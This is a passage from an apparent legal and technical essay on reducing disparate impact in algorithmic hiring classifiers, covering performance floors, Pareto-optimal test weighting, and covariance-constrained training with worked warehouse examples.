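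$$0.059>\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\times0.001}{0.03}},$$

which requires $\kappa$ to be below about 0.05. Rothblum and Yona conclude that a builder should switch only if fairness is twenty times as important as accuracy.

That result is surprisingly demanding, given that the fairer model more than halves the gap and raises the error by less than 1%. A performance floor with a loss allowance of 1% would accept the fairer model, and a judge might well call the two models substantially equally valid. The result depends heavily on the conversion formula. Rothblum and Yona chose the formula so that at $\kappa=1$ no rival can disqualify the most accurate predictor possible, and its square root gives a lot of weight to very small losses of accuracy. This choice is mathematically convenient but has no basis in employment law.

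Disqualification handles one situation better than a floor. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one favours men by ten points and the other favours women by ten. If the builder measures only the size of the gap, the models tie and a floor could return either. Disqualification rules out both, because each is fairer to the group the other disadvantages. The builder may then have to choose between them at random for each applicant.

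A court would still have no rule for how much accuracy a builder should give up for a given reduction in disparity, because judges have not settled how effective an alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes similar vagueness in consumer lending, where few financial institutions apply rigid rules. The federal housing department rejected the "equally effective" standard in 2013 and again in 2023. Hays and colleagues quote the department as saying that an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more, which leaves the acceptable loss of accuracy unspecified.

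### Allowing disparity only through job-related factors

A limit, a floor and an exchange rate all treat the disparity as a single number, whatever its source. But in court, an employer that proves a lifting test is necessary has justified only the disparity from that test, not the disparity from another feature in the same model.

Conditional parity reflects this distinction. It requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in the job-related factors $w$:

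$$P(\text{selected}\mid z=1,w)=P(\text{selected}\mid z=0,w)\quad\text{for every value of }w.$$

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, illustrate conditional parity with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women. Within departments, however, there was a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to more competitive departments. Conditional parity and equal overall rates therefore do not imply each other.

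Whether a model satisfies conditional parity depends on which factors the builder lists. The warehouse's original model uses only a forklift certificate and an unbroken work history. If both are listed, the model satisfies conditional parity because it treats men and women with the same two answers identically, but its impact ratio is still 0.625. If only the certificate is listed, the model fails because it selects 80% of certified men and 50% of certified women. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can game the test by choosing the factors, and recommends leaving that choice to domain experts or legal officials.

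*Griggs* shows how the test can go wrong. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, point out that comparing only Black and white applicants who had diplomas would have hidden much of the disparity, even though the diploma rule was the practice the plaintiffs were challenging. They suggest using all the available data to estimate how qualified each person is, then comparing the groups at the same estimated level. If diplomas don't predict good work, applicants with and without them will have similar estimates, and the comparison will show the rule's unjustified effect.

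Jung and colleagues tried this on data from 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The disparities were substantially larger than those estimated by an ordinary regression that controlled for everything in the data. In hiring, though, the method needs labels that measure job performance fairly, because it treats any factor that helps predict them as justified.

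Causal fairness analysis goes further and separates the routes by which a protected attribute can affect a decision. Sex might influence the decision directly, or indirectly through a factor such as lifting ability. Sex and the decision may also be associated through a background factor, such as age, that sex does not cause. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, set a rule for each path $k$:

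$$E_k(z\to\hat y)=\begin{cases}E_k(z\to y) & \text{if path } k \text{ is job related},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $E_k$ is the difference transmitted along the path, $\hat y$ is the model's prediction and $y$ is the actual outcome. A job-related path may therefore produce as much disparity in the predictions as it does in real performance, but no more. If no path is job related, the rule requires statistical parity. If every path is, it leads to predictive parity, which means that people with the same prediction do equally well whichever group they belong to.

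Plečko and Bareinboim tested the rule on predictions of reoffending in Broward County, Florida. As they allowed more paths, the predictions became more accurate and the racial disparity grew. Choosing which factors count as job-related therefore sets the trade-off between accuracy and disparity, much as choosing $\gamma$ does, but an employer can defend the list one factor at a time.

A cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in selection. Suppose a company used to hire 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants, and trains a model whose scores depend only on sex. The model gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, so a cutoff of 0.50 selects all the men and none of the women. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses this example to distinguish two standards. Strong business necessity allows the cutoff to enlarge a justified difference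 in scores, and weak business necessity does not. *Lanning*, which required the employer to justify the pass mark itself, is closer to the weak version.

### A lifting requirement

Suppose the warehouse hires loaders who have to lift 25-kilogram crates. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, 80 men and 50 women can lift them. Of those who can, 48 men and 17 women also have an unbroken work history, and the model selects exactly those 65 people. The selection rates are 48% for men and 17% for women, a gap of 31 percentage points.

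If the warehouse instead filled the 65 places at random from everyone who can lift the crates, it would select 40 men and 25 women on average, a gap of 15 points. By this comparison, lifting explains 15 of the 31 points and work history explains the other 16. The split depends partly on the method. Plečko and Bareinboim's approach would calculate how many women the model would select if it accepted women who can lift at the same 60% rate as men who can lift. The model would select 30 instead of 17, so this approach attributes 13 points to work history.

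Suppose also that, among applicants who can lift the crates, 90% of those with an unbroken history would meet the warehouse's target, compared with 84% of those with a break.

| Who gets the 65 places, among those who can lift | Men | Women | Share of male lifters selected | Share of female lifters selected | Hires who meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an unbroken history | 48 | 17 | 60% | 34% | 90% |
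| Names drawn by lot | 40 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| Those with a break in their history | 32 | 33 | 40% | 66% | 84% |

If lifting is the only factor the employer can justify, only the lottery satisfies conditional parity. With a performance floor of 84%, the optimisation would produce a rule that hires only applicants with a career break. That rule almost eliminates the disparity, but it does so by favouring people with career breaks, who are more often women, to offset the justified gap from lifting. Applicants rejected for having a steady work record would have good reason to complain and might well allege intentional discrimination.

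The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. If only 70% of lifters with a break would meet the target, the lottery's success rate falls to 80%, below the floor. Under the floor, the employer can then keep giving weight to work history, but under conditional parity it must first add work history to the list. The floor seems closer to the law in this case, because a twenty-point difference between lifters with and without a break is the kind of evidence that could justify using work history.

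Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, connect the two approaches by calculating how much disparity a builder removes on each path per unit of performance lost. Switching from the original model to the lottery removes 16 points of disparity and lowers the success rate by 3 points, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Suppose 60% of applicants who cannot lift the crates would still meet the target with help from colleagues. Extending the lottery to all 200 applicants would then remove the remaining 15 points of disparity but lower the success rate from 87% to about 78%, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The employer therefore has a much better case for keeping the lifting requirement than for keeping work history.

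Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a serious objection to causal rules in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that, under mild assumptions, when a policy obeys any of several popular causal rules, there is almost always another policy that achieves both better performance and more diversity. In their simulated college with 100,000 applicants, two of the rules required giving every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of preparation.

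The warehouse's lottery has a similar weakness. The employer could hire 39 men with unbroken histories, all 17 women with unbroken histories and 9 women with breaks. It would then hire one more woman than under the lottery, with a success rate of 89%. However, it would treat men and women with the same work history differently. The better policies in Nilforoshan and colleagues' proof also use a separate cutoff for each group, which Title VII forbids for employment tests. Their objection is therefore weaker in hiring than where the law allows separate cutoffs.

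For most hiring classifiers, the best choice is a performance floor combined with a list of job-related factors. The builder should first remove any input that the employer couldn't justify individually, then minimise disparity while keeping performance above the floor. In the warehouse, removing work history prevents the model from favouring people with career breaks. The builder should also make any proven requirement, such as the ability to lift the crates, a condition of entry. Otherwise, with a floor of 84%, the optimisation could reduce the disparity by allocating as many as seven of the 65 places to people who cannot lift them.

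### From legal elements to formulas

None of the four approaches represents the burden of proof. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* reverses it, describing a plaintiff who argues business necessity by showing that no less discriminatory practice achieves the same utility. Who has the burden may affect the outcome of a case, even though the formulas stay the same. If the test data are inconclusive about whether an alternative performs as well as the employer's model, the plaintiff loses at the third step, because the plaintiff has the burden there.

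| Legal element | Disparity limit | Performance floor | Exchange rate | Job-related factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The limit $c$ | The quantity to minimise | The gap $D$ | The gap that the listed factors do not explain |
| The particular practice that causes it | None | None | None | The factor or causal path |
| Business necessity | None | The floor, if the labels measure the job | Accuracy, if the labels measure the job | The list of factors |
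| Less discriminatory alternative | None | A model above the floor with less disparity | A rival that disqualifies the model | None |
| How effective the alternative must be | None | The loss allowance $\gamma$ | The rate $\kappa$ | None |
| The employer's refusal to adopt it | None | None | None | None |
| Who bears the burden of proof | None | None | None | None |
| Intentional discrimination | None | None | None | In part, the direct effect of the protected attribute |

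## Setting the performance floor

A performance floor can stand for business necessity only if it reflects what the job requires. If it reflects how well a model imitates past recruiters, the optimisation will still find the model with the least disparity among those that meet the floor, but the result will not be evidence of necessity. The employer has to decide what the model should predict, how to measure its performance, and how far that performance may fall below the best available.

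### What the model predicts

Suppose 100 men and 100 women work at the warehouse, and 80 of each do the job well. Supervisors give good ratings to all 80 of the good men but to only 60 of the 80 good women. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly has an accuracy of 100% and an impact ratio of 0.75. A model that identifies every good worker selects 80 men and 80 women, but its predictions differ from the ratings for 20 women, so its measured accuracy is 90%. An employer that lets accuracy fall by no more than 5% would keep the biased model and reject the second one, even though the second is right about every worker.

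The warehouse could not detect the mistake from the ratings alone. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a paper on mortgage lending, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) note that the usual fairness metrics compare groups without necessarily accounting for bias already in the data. The warehouse would need separate evidence, such as counts of orders picked and errors made, to check whether the ratings match workers' actual performance.

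Past hiring decisions are worse labels than ratings because they record only the recruiters' judgement. The argument that this judgement is a rational guide should fail under *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, though an employer might make it under the Justice Department's lenient reading. Black and colleagues want employers to search for less discriminatory models, but they would require even an employer that had searched thoroughly to show that its algorithm measures relevant job skills.

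Even with accurate records, someone still has to decide which parts of the job count. Industrial psychologists distinguish task performance (the core duties) from contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. In *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007) gave task performance three times the weight of contextual performance in their main example, and described such weights as essentially a matter of organisational policy.

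That policy affects the disparity. Their example combines four selection tools, using estimates of how well each predicts the two kinds of performance. On those estimates, the combination that best predicts task performance alone separates the average scores of Black and white applicants by about 0.75 standard deviations, compared with about 0.53 for the combination that best predicts contextual performance alone. An employer that values teamwork but trains its model only on output therefore adds to the disparity before optimisation begins.

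### Which measure of performance to use

The optimisation usually limits loss because it is convenient for training. But an employer cares about whom it hires, and the same change to the model can reduce performance much more on one measure than on another.

Among the 1,000 certified workers in the warehouse's records, 90% of those with an unbroken work history met the picking target, compared with 84% of those with a break. If the builder removes work history from the model, every applicant with a certificate gets the same score, and the warehouse fills its 78 places by lottery.

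| Measure | With work history | Without it | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% | None |
| Loss | 0.382 | 0.386 | 1% |
| Expected number of the 78 hires who meet the target | 70.2 | 68.6 | 2.3% |
| Validity (correlation with meeting the target) | 0.09 | 0 | All of it |

An employer willing to accept a 2% drop in performance could remove work history if it measured performance by accuracy or loss, but not if it used validity or the number of successful hires.

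Accuracy is a poor measure here because workers with and without a break are both likely to succeed. Both models predict that everyone will meet the target, and are right 87% of the time. Loss is flawed for a different reason: it can change without affecting who is hired. Halving every score in a trained model would raise the loss, but the employer would hire the same people because the ranking of applicants would stay the same.

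The Uniform Guidelines use validity as their measure, which has the advantage of being familiar to industrial psychologists and judges. But it covers the whole range of applicants, including those with no chance of being hired. It can also exaggerate small differences, as in the warehouse, where work history accounts for all of a very low correlation.

The most relevant measure is usually the expected job performance of the people the employer would hire for a fixed number of places. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the average job performance of the selected candidates at a given selection rate. Like the impact ratio, this measure is awkward to use in training, but a builder can train with a limit on loss and then check that the finished model meets a floor on expected performance.

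All four measures compare one model with another, whereas *Lanning* calls for an absolute figure, the success rate just below the cutoff.

### Pareto-optimal weighting of tests

Personnel psychologists worked on this problem before computer scientists did. Employers often combine several tests into one score, and regression gives the weights that best predict performance. De Corte and colleagues describe employers asking whether other weights could predict performance nearly as well with less disparity. Psychologists could answer only by trying different weights.

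Their solution was to calculate the whole trade-off curve. The procedure first finds the weights that maximise the expected performance of the people hired and those that maximise the impact ratio, then finds evenly spaced points on the curve between them. Psychologists call the weights on the curve Pareto-optimal. The calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves, with the same spread and correlations in both groups but different averages.

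In the main example, a quarter of the applicants are Black and the rest are white. The employer hires 15% of all applicants, using a cognitive ability test, a structured interview, a measure of conscientiousness, and biodata, which is a questionnaire about a person's background and experience.

| Point on the curve | Expected performance of hires | Impact ratio | Cognitive test | Interview | Conscientiousness | Biodata |
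|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance | 0.78 | 0.30 | 28% | 34% | 12% | 26% |
| About 5% lower | 0.74 | 0.48 | 9% | 45% | 15% | 31% |
| About 10% lower | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0% | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Four-fifths rule | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0% |

The percentages are weights, and expected performance is in standard deviations. Giving up 5% of performance raises the hiring of Black applicants by about half, mostly by reducing the weight on the cognitive test. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 requires giving up 40% of performance, and no court is likely to call performance that much lower substantially equal.

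In the same example, weightings with an impact ratio of 0.48 have expected performance ranging from 0.52 to 0.74. An employer that guessed at the weights instead of searching for the best ones could therefore lose as much as 0.22 in expected performance without reducing disparity.

### A worked example with two tests

A smaller case is easy to check by hand. Suppose that, within each group, two tests have validities of 0.5 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The two groups' average scores differ by 1.0 standard deviation on the first test and 0.2 on the second.

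If the tests have weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, the validity $V$ of the combined score and the gap $G$ between the groups are

$$V=\frac{0.5a_1+0.4a_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+0.4a_1a_2}},\qquad G=\frac{1.0a_1+0.2a_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+0.4a_1a_2}}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the combined score. Validity is highest when the first test has 1.4 times the weight of the second, which gives $V=1.1/1.876=0.586$ and $G=1.6/1.876=0.85$.

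If scores follow a bell curve and 30% of the higher-scoring group pass, the cutoff is 0.524 standard deviations above that group's average and $0.524+G$ above the lower-scoring group's average. With the best weighting, $0.524+G$ is 1.377, so 8.4% of the lower-scoring group pass and the impact ratio is 0.084/0.30 = 0.28.

| Weighting | Weight on first test, if the second has 1 | Validity | Gap | Impact ratio |
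|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best validity | 1.40 | 0.586 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 1% less validity | 0.98 | 0.580 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 5% less validity | 0.63 | 0.557 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Second test alone | 0 | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

More people pass as the gap shrinks, so an employer with a fixed number of places would have to raise the cutoff. If the groups were the same size, the four ratios would then be 0.28, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.75.

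The first small loss of validity is the most productive. For these two tests, the smallest gap an employer can achieve while keeping a share $k$ of the best validity is

$$G(k)=0.853\,k-0.522\sqrt{1-k^2}.$$

Because of the square root, giving up the first 1% of validity narrows the gap by 0.08, while giving up the next 4% narrows it by only another 0.12. An employer that refuses to give up any validity therefore misses the largest reduction in disparity per point of validity lost.

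Using the second test alone gives up about a third of the best validity and still fails the four-fifths rule. The optimisation could reduce the gap further only by giving the first test a negative weight, so applicants would lose points for doing well on it. De Corte and colleagues let users of their program rule out negative weights, because such weights penalise applicants for valued, job-related qualities. Anyone who sets a large loss allowance should also rule them out.

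Giving up validity also hurts some people in the group the employer wants to help. An applicant from the lower-scoring group who scores one standard deviation above the other group's average on the first test, and exactly at that average on the second, passes under the best weighting but fails under the one that gives up 5% of validity. Zhang and colleagues find a similar effect in models trained to limit disparity, which can penalise highly qualified minority candidates whose answers resemble those of the majority. They also prove that, unless the ordinary model already met the limit, people with the same score will almost always perform differently on average depending on their group.

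### Whether the gains hold for new applicants

The two-test example treats the validities and gaps as known. In practice an employer estimates them from a sample, so some of the expected reduction in disparity can disappear with new applicants, as it can with any trained model.

Song, Wee and Newman (2017) measured this effect in simulations in *Diversity shrinkage*. For combinations of cognitive and other tests, it was sizable in samples of 500 people or fewer, and larger when the expected improvement in diversity was large. For combinations of specific cognitive tests, it was usually negligible in samples of at least 100. Despite the shrinkage, the optimised weights typically outperformed equal weights once the sample reached 100.

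*Robustness, sensitivity and sampling variability of Pareto-optimal selection system solutions* (De Corte, Sackett and Lievens, 2019) illustrates how large the shrinkage can be. With samples of only 40 people, the weights that most favoured diversity were predicted to select 21% of minority applicants on average, but they selected 12% in the population the samples came from. For the weights that most favoured performance, the rate fell only from 8% to 6%. In the paper's main simulation, which covered 3,888 combinations of conditions, Pareto-optimal systems still did better than the alternatives, including equal weights.

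Later work is slightly less favourable to optimised weights. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2022) found that they did better on average than fixed weights with 100 or more applicants, but that fixed weights could match them even with 500. The two-test example suggests why. Weighting the tests equally gives up less than 1% of the best validity and has a gap of 0.77, so an employer could almost exactly match the 1% optimisation without optimising.

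Psychologists have also developed ways to reduce the shrinkage. *Adverse Impact Reduction and Job Performance Optimization via Pareto-Optimal Weighting* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for estimating shrinkage along the whole curve and a way of choosing weights that are less prone to it. *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) tests regression with a penalty on group differences. In six real assessment settings, this method had similar validity to other methods and a lower risk of adverse impact.

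Validity shrinks very little between training and new applicants with samples of 100 or more, so a model that clears the performance floor in training will probably clear it in use. The reduction in disparity is less reliable. A builder who checks only the floor on held-out data could easily miss that this reduction, which was the reason for giving up performance, has been lost.

### How much performance to give up

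De Corte and colleagues say that the meaning of "substantially equal" is a value judgement, and that some people might accept a 1% loss and others 5% or 10%. An employer can try to avoid that judgement by allowing no loss, or only a loss within statistical error. It can also make the judgement openly by stating what a loss would cost.

Allowing no loss in performance fits a literal reading of "equally effective" and leaves only the best weighting of the two tests, which has an impact ratio of 0.28. A court that accepted "substantially equally valid" might well prefer the weighting that gives up 1% of performance and raises the ratio to 0.33. Tobia argues that no reduction in disparity is too small to count when a plaintiff offers an alternative, so this modest rise could be enough.

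Black and colleagues describe a dispute about statistical error involving the lender Upstart, which had agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model for disparities. The monitor drew a 68% band of 10 points either side of the model's average performance on Upstart's own metric, and a 95% band of 20 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted a model whose performance might land anywhere in those bands, so an alternative inside them would probably serve the business about as well.

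One alternative within the narrow band significantly reduced the disparities in approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants. Another reduced them more but was only within the wide band. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how to decide whether models perform comparably.

The monitor's argument is reasonable, but statistical error is a weak basis for a floor because it depends on how much data the employer has. If an employer estimates the best validity of 0.586 from 100 workers, the 95% margin of error is about 0.13, or 22% of the validity. With 10,000 workers it is about 2%. Setting the floor below the best validity by those margins would produce an impact ratio of about 0.65 in the small study and 0.35 in the large one, although the tests and the job are the same. Comparing two weightings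 on the same workers gives a smaller margin because chance variation in the sample affects both, but that margin also shrinks as the data grow. A plaintiff might also have to show that two models perform equally well, and failing to detect a difference between them does not prove this.

Stating what the allowance costs ties it to the business. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a worked software example, gives the figures needed to calculate that cost. If an employer hires the top fifth of applicants, the people hired average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the combined score. Multiplying 1.40 by the score's validity gives their expected job performance in standard deviations, each of which the example values at $60,000.

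For the best weighting of the two tests, this gives 1.40 × 0.586 × $60,000, or about $49,000 per hire compared with hiring at random, ignoring the gap between groups for simplicity. Giving up 1% of validity costs about $490 per hire, and 5% costs about $2,500. The $60,000 is an assumption, and an employer could inflate it to protect a model it likes. But the other side can use evidence about wages and output to challenge a stated dollar figure more easily than a bare percentage.

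The law gives some support to weighing cost against disparity. Black and colleagues cite a 1971 EEOC decision under which the expense an employer should reasonably bear rises in proportion to the disparity. Under the Justice Department's opinion, the employer would instead decide any debatable question of cost.

| Reading of the law | What to predict | How to measure it | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
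| Minimum qualifications (*Lanning*) | Successful performance of the job | Success rate just below the cutoff | Any loss that keeps hires above the minimum |
| "Also serve" the employer's interest (*Albemarle*) | Important elements of the job | Expected performance of hires | A stated cost the business can reasonably bear |
| "Substantially equally valid" (Uniform Guidelines) | Important work behaviour | Validity | A small stated loss |
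| "Equally effective" (Justice Department) | Any valid business purpose | Any rational measure, including cost | None |

*Lanning* concerns the employer's defence, while the other three standards in the table describe how good a plaintiff's alternative must be. The optimisation uses one floor for both, which is awkward because the defence may require an absolute level of performance, while the alternative is judged by a percentage of what the employer's model achieves. Where the job has a genuine minimum, the builder should impose it separately. For the comparison with the employer's model, a stated loss in the expected performance of hires is usually the easiest allowance to defend.

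The employer also has to decide when to choose the allowance. De Corte and colleagues recommend calculating the whole curve first, because people find it hard to set priorities without seeing the options. In a lawsuit, though, an employer that saw the curve first may appear to have set the floor to protect the model it preferred. A sensible compromise is to settle the label, the measure and the value of performance before calculating the curve.

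### The disparity above the floor

Every weighting in the two-test table has the smallest gap possible for its validity, at least if negative weights are not allowed. An employer could therefore describe any of them as the least discriminatory model above its floor, whether the impact ratio is 0.28 or 0.78. If the employer sets the floor at the performance of its best model, that model will look necessary however much disparity it causes. The optimisation can show that no weighting above the floor has a smaller gap, but the employer has to justify the floor with other evidence.

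If the employer sets the floor at 95% of the best validity, about 12% of the lower-scoring group pass, compared with 30% of the higher-scoring group. The employer still has to explain why it needs 95%, why it gives the first test so much weight, and why it chose that cutoff. The most useful evidence would come from people who do well enough on the second test alone but fail on the combined score. If most of them could do the job, the floor is too high on a strict reading of business necessity.

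The floor also depends on which tests the employer considered. *Reducing Adverse Impact by Hiring on Vocational Interests* (Wee, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that adding measures of applicants' interests could increase diversity with no loss of validity, if the interests were relevant to the job. Suppose the employer in the two-test example adds a third test with a validity of 0.3, no gap between the groups, and no correlation with the other tests. It could then keep the original validity of 0.586 while cutting the gap from 0.85 to 0.38, which raises the impact ratio from 0.28 to 0.61. With only the first two tests, an employer that allowed no loss of validity would have concluded that all of the original disparity was necessary.

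## Training for the least disparity above the floor

Once an employer has set a performance floor, a builder needs a training method that finds the model with the least disparity among those that meet it. Zafar and colleagues published one in 2017 and, as far as they knew, were the first to build the business necessity defence into training. They overstated what the law requires, but that doesn't affect how the method works. It replaces the impact ratio with a simpler quantity, the decision boundary covariance. A computer can minimise the covariance reliably, but it doesn't always change in step with the ratio.

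### Why the impact ratio is hard to optimise

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and most small steps leave the impact ratio exactly where it was, because nobody crosses the cutoff.

If the builder of the warehouse's model cuts the weight on work history from 1 to 0.5, or even to 0.01, the same 48 men and 30 women still have the highest scores. The ratio stays at 0.625 until the weight reaches zero, when all 120 certificate holders tie.

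The ratio is also not convex, so finding a good solution doesn't guarantee that there isn't a better one elsewhere. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of scores on each of two tests, but the two scores are more strongly correlated for men. Selecting on either test alone gives equal selection rates. Selecting the top few percent on the average of the two favours men, because more men do very well on both. A search that gradually shifts weight from one test to the other therefore has to pass through models that favour men.

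### Decision boundary covariance

Zafar and colleagues avoid both problems by working with scores instead of decisions. The decision boundary separates selection from rejection, and a person's score $s_i$ gives their side of the boundary and their distance from it. The covariance between group membership $z_i$ and score is the average of $(z_i-\bar z)\,s_i$ over all the records, and it is proportional to the gap between the two groups' average scores.

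To find the exact relationship, let $q$ be group 1's share of the records, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the two groups' average scores. Since $z_i$ is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, its average $\bar z$ is $q$. Each person in group 1 adds $(1-q)s_i$ to the sum, and each person in group 0 adds $-q\,s_i$. The scores in group 1 total $qn\,m_1$ and those in group 0 total $(1-q)n\,m_0$, so

$$C(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\big[(1-q)\,qn\,m_1-q\,(1-q)n\,m_0\big]=q(1-q)(m_1-m_0).$$

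*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states the same identity as a theorem. In the warehouse example, men average 2.0 points and women 1.7. Each sex makes up half the applicants, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075.

The factor $q(1-q)$ makes covariances hard to compare between datasets. Zafar and colleagues tested their method on one dataset in which 32% of people are women, where the factor is 0.22, and on another in which 95% of people belong to the protected group, where it is 0.046. The same gap in average scores gives a covariance nearly five times as large in the first dataset as in the second.

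In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the gap in average scores is

$$m_1-m_0=\sum_j\theta_j\,(\bar x_{1j}-\bar x_{0j}),$$

where $\bar x_{1j}$ and $\bar x_{0j}$ are the two groups' averages on input $j$. A builder can therefore see exactly where the covariance comes from. In the warehouse, the certificate contributes nothing because 60% of each sex has one, and work history contributes all of it. The formula also explains why the optimisation sometimes rewards career breaks or penalises good test results. A negative weight on an input where men do better lowers the covariance as effectively as a positive weight on one where women do better.

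### Minimising the covariance under a loss ceiling

The training problem is to find the smallest $|C(\theta)|$ with a loss of at most $(1+\gamma)L(\theta^*)$. For logistic regression this problem is convex. The covariance is a weighted sum of the weights $\theta$, so its absolute value is V-shaped and has no false low points. The loss is bowl-shaped, because its curvature in any direction $v$ is

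$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)^2,$$

which is never negative. Here $x_i$ includes a constant 1 for the intercept $\theta_0$. The weights that keep the loss under the ceiling therefore form a single region without dents, and any solution that can't be improved by a small step is the best one available. An employer using this method can say that no other weights on the same inputs give a lower covariance at that loss on the training records. It can't say the same about the impact ratio or about accuracy.

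The bowl shape also explains why small allowances achieve so much. Near the bottom of a bowl, loss rises with the square of the distance moved, while covariance falls in proportion to the distance. If $c$ holds the covariance of each input with group membership and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's curvature at $\theta^*$, the largest reduction in covariance that an allowance $\gamma$ can achieve is roughly

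$$\sqrt{2\gamma\,L(\theta^*)\;c^{\top}H^{-1}c}.$$

Quadrupling the allowance only about doubles the reduction in disparity. In the depot job from the earlier comparison of limits and floors, an allowance of 1% lowers the disparity from 0.20 to 0.15, an allowance of 4% lowers it to 0.10, and removing it entirely takes an allowance of 16%.

A builder would go through these steps:

1. Train the unconstrained classifier and record its loss, $L(\theta^*)$.
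2. Fix the largest $\gamma$ the business can accept, before seeing what it achieves.
3. Starting from the unconstrained weights, minimise $|C(\theta)|$ while keeping the loss under the ceiling.
4. Set the cutoff that fills the available places, then measure the impact ratio and the expected performance of the hires on held-out records.
5. Repeat with smaller values of $\gamma$, keep the model with the best ratio that still meets the performance floor, and test it once more on fresh records.

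The repetition in the last step matters because the model with the lowest covariance may not have the best impact ratio.

The original code is public, in a repository called *fair classification*. fairensics, a Python package that adapts it, uses a general-purpose solver for the third step and prints a warning if the solver does not converge. The package's code correctly sets the ceiling at $(1+\gamma)L(\theta^*)$, but its documentation gives $(1-\gamma)L(\theta^*)$, which no model could meet if $\gamma$ is above zero.

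The package also minimises the covariance for only one protected attribute and ignores any others. An employer concerned about both race and sex could instead minimise the larger of their covariances, which keeps the problem convex. For limiting disparity, Zafar and colleagues suggest separate constraints for combinations such as Black women, and the employer could include covariances for the same combinations when minimising it.

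### The per-person version

A single ceiling on total loss lets the optimisation make predictions much worse for a few people as long as the average stays low. Zafar and colleagues therefore offer a version with a separate ceiling for each person:

$$\min_\theta\; |C(\theta)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_i(\theta)\le(1+\gamma_i)\,L_i(\theta^*)\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on person $i$'s record and $\gamma_i$ is that person's allowance.

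If the unconstrained classifier gives someone with a good label a probability of 0.8, it selects them because 0.8 is above 0.5. Their loss is 0.22 and would have to reach 0.69 for the probability to fall to 0.5, so any $\gamma_i$ up to about 2.1 keeps them selected. Someone who starts at 0.6 is certain to stay selected only if $\gamma_i$ is at most 0.36.

Setting $\gamma_i$ to zero stops a person's probability of selection from falling only if their label is good, though the 2017 paper states this without that condition. If the label is bad, a higher probability means a higher loss, so the ceiling on loss stops the probability from rising but doesn't prevent rejection. In the 2019 journal version, Zafar and colleagues describe the guarantee more carefully, as applying to people whom the unconstrained classifier classified correctly.

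The experiments used a more direct rule. If the unconstrained classifier had selected someone in the better-off group, that person's score had to stay on the selected side of the boundary, whatever their label. Everyone else had a loss ceiling with the same allowance. In the income data, therefore, no man in the training records could go from selected to rejected, while a woman could. The fairensics code gives this guarantee to selected people whose protected attribute has the value 1, so a builder who codes women as 1 would protect women instead.

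Giving the guarantee to only one sex is a strange choice for an employer trying to avoid treating people differently by sex. A builder could extend it to everyone the original model selected, though this would leave less room to reduce the disparity.

The per-person version is also a poor fit for most hiring. If the warehouse has 78 places and none of the 78 people selected may lose theirs, nobody else can get one. The guarantee makes more sense for a test with a pass mark, such as one that qualifies people for a register, where one person's success doesn't exclude another's. Even there, it covers only people in the training records, not new applicants, and raising the cutoff later would break it for some of the people it covers.

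### The Adult and Bank experiments

Zafar and colleagues tested the method on the Bank data about term deposits and on the Adult data, which come from the US census and record whether people earned more than $50,000. They split each dataset at random five times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results. They left the protected attribute out of the model's inputs.

| | Adult | Bank |
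|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 41,188 |
| Inputs | 14 | 20 |
| Protected group | 14,695 women | 39,210 clients aged 25 to 60 |
| Good labels, protected group | 11% | 10% |
| Good labels, everyone else | 31% | 34% |
| Accuracy of the unconstrained classifier | 84.6% | 91.1% |
| Selection rates, protected group and everyone else | 8% and 26% | 6% and 25% |
| Impact ratio | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of rejecting everyone | 75.2% | 88.7% |

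In both datasets, the unconstrained classifier made the disparity worse than it was in the labels, where the ratios are 0.36 and 0.30. The last row of the table shows that on the Bank data, a model that rejects everyone is only 2.4 points less accurate than the trained one, so a one-point fall in accuracy would be a large share of the trained model's advantage.

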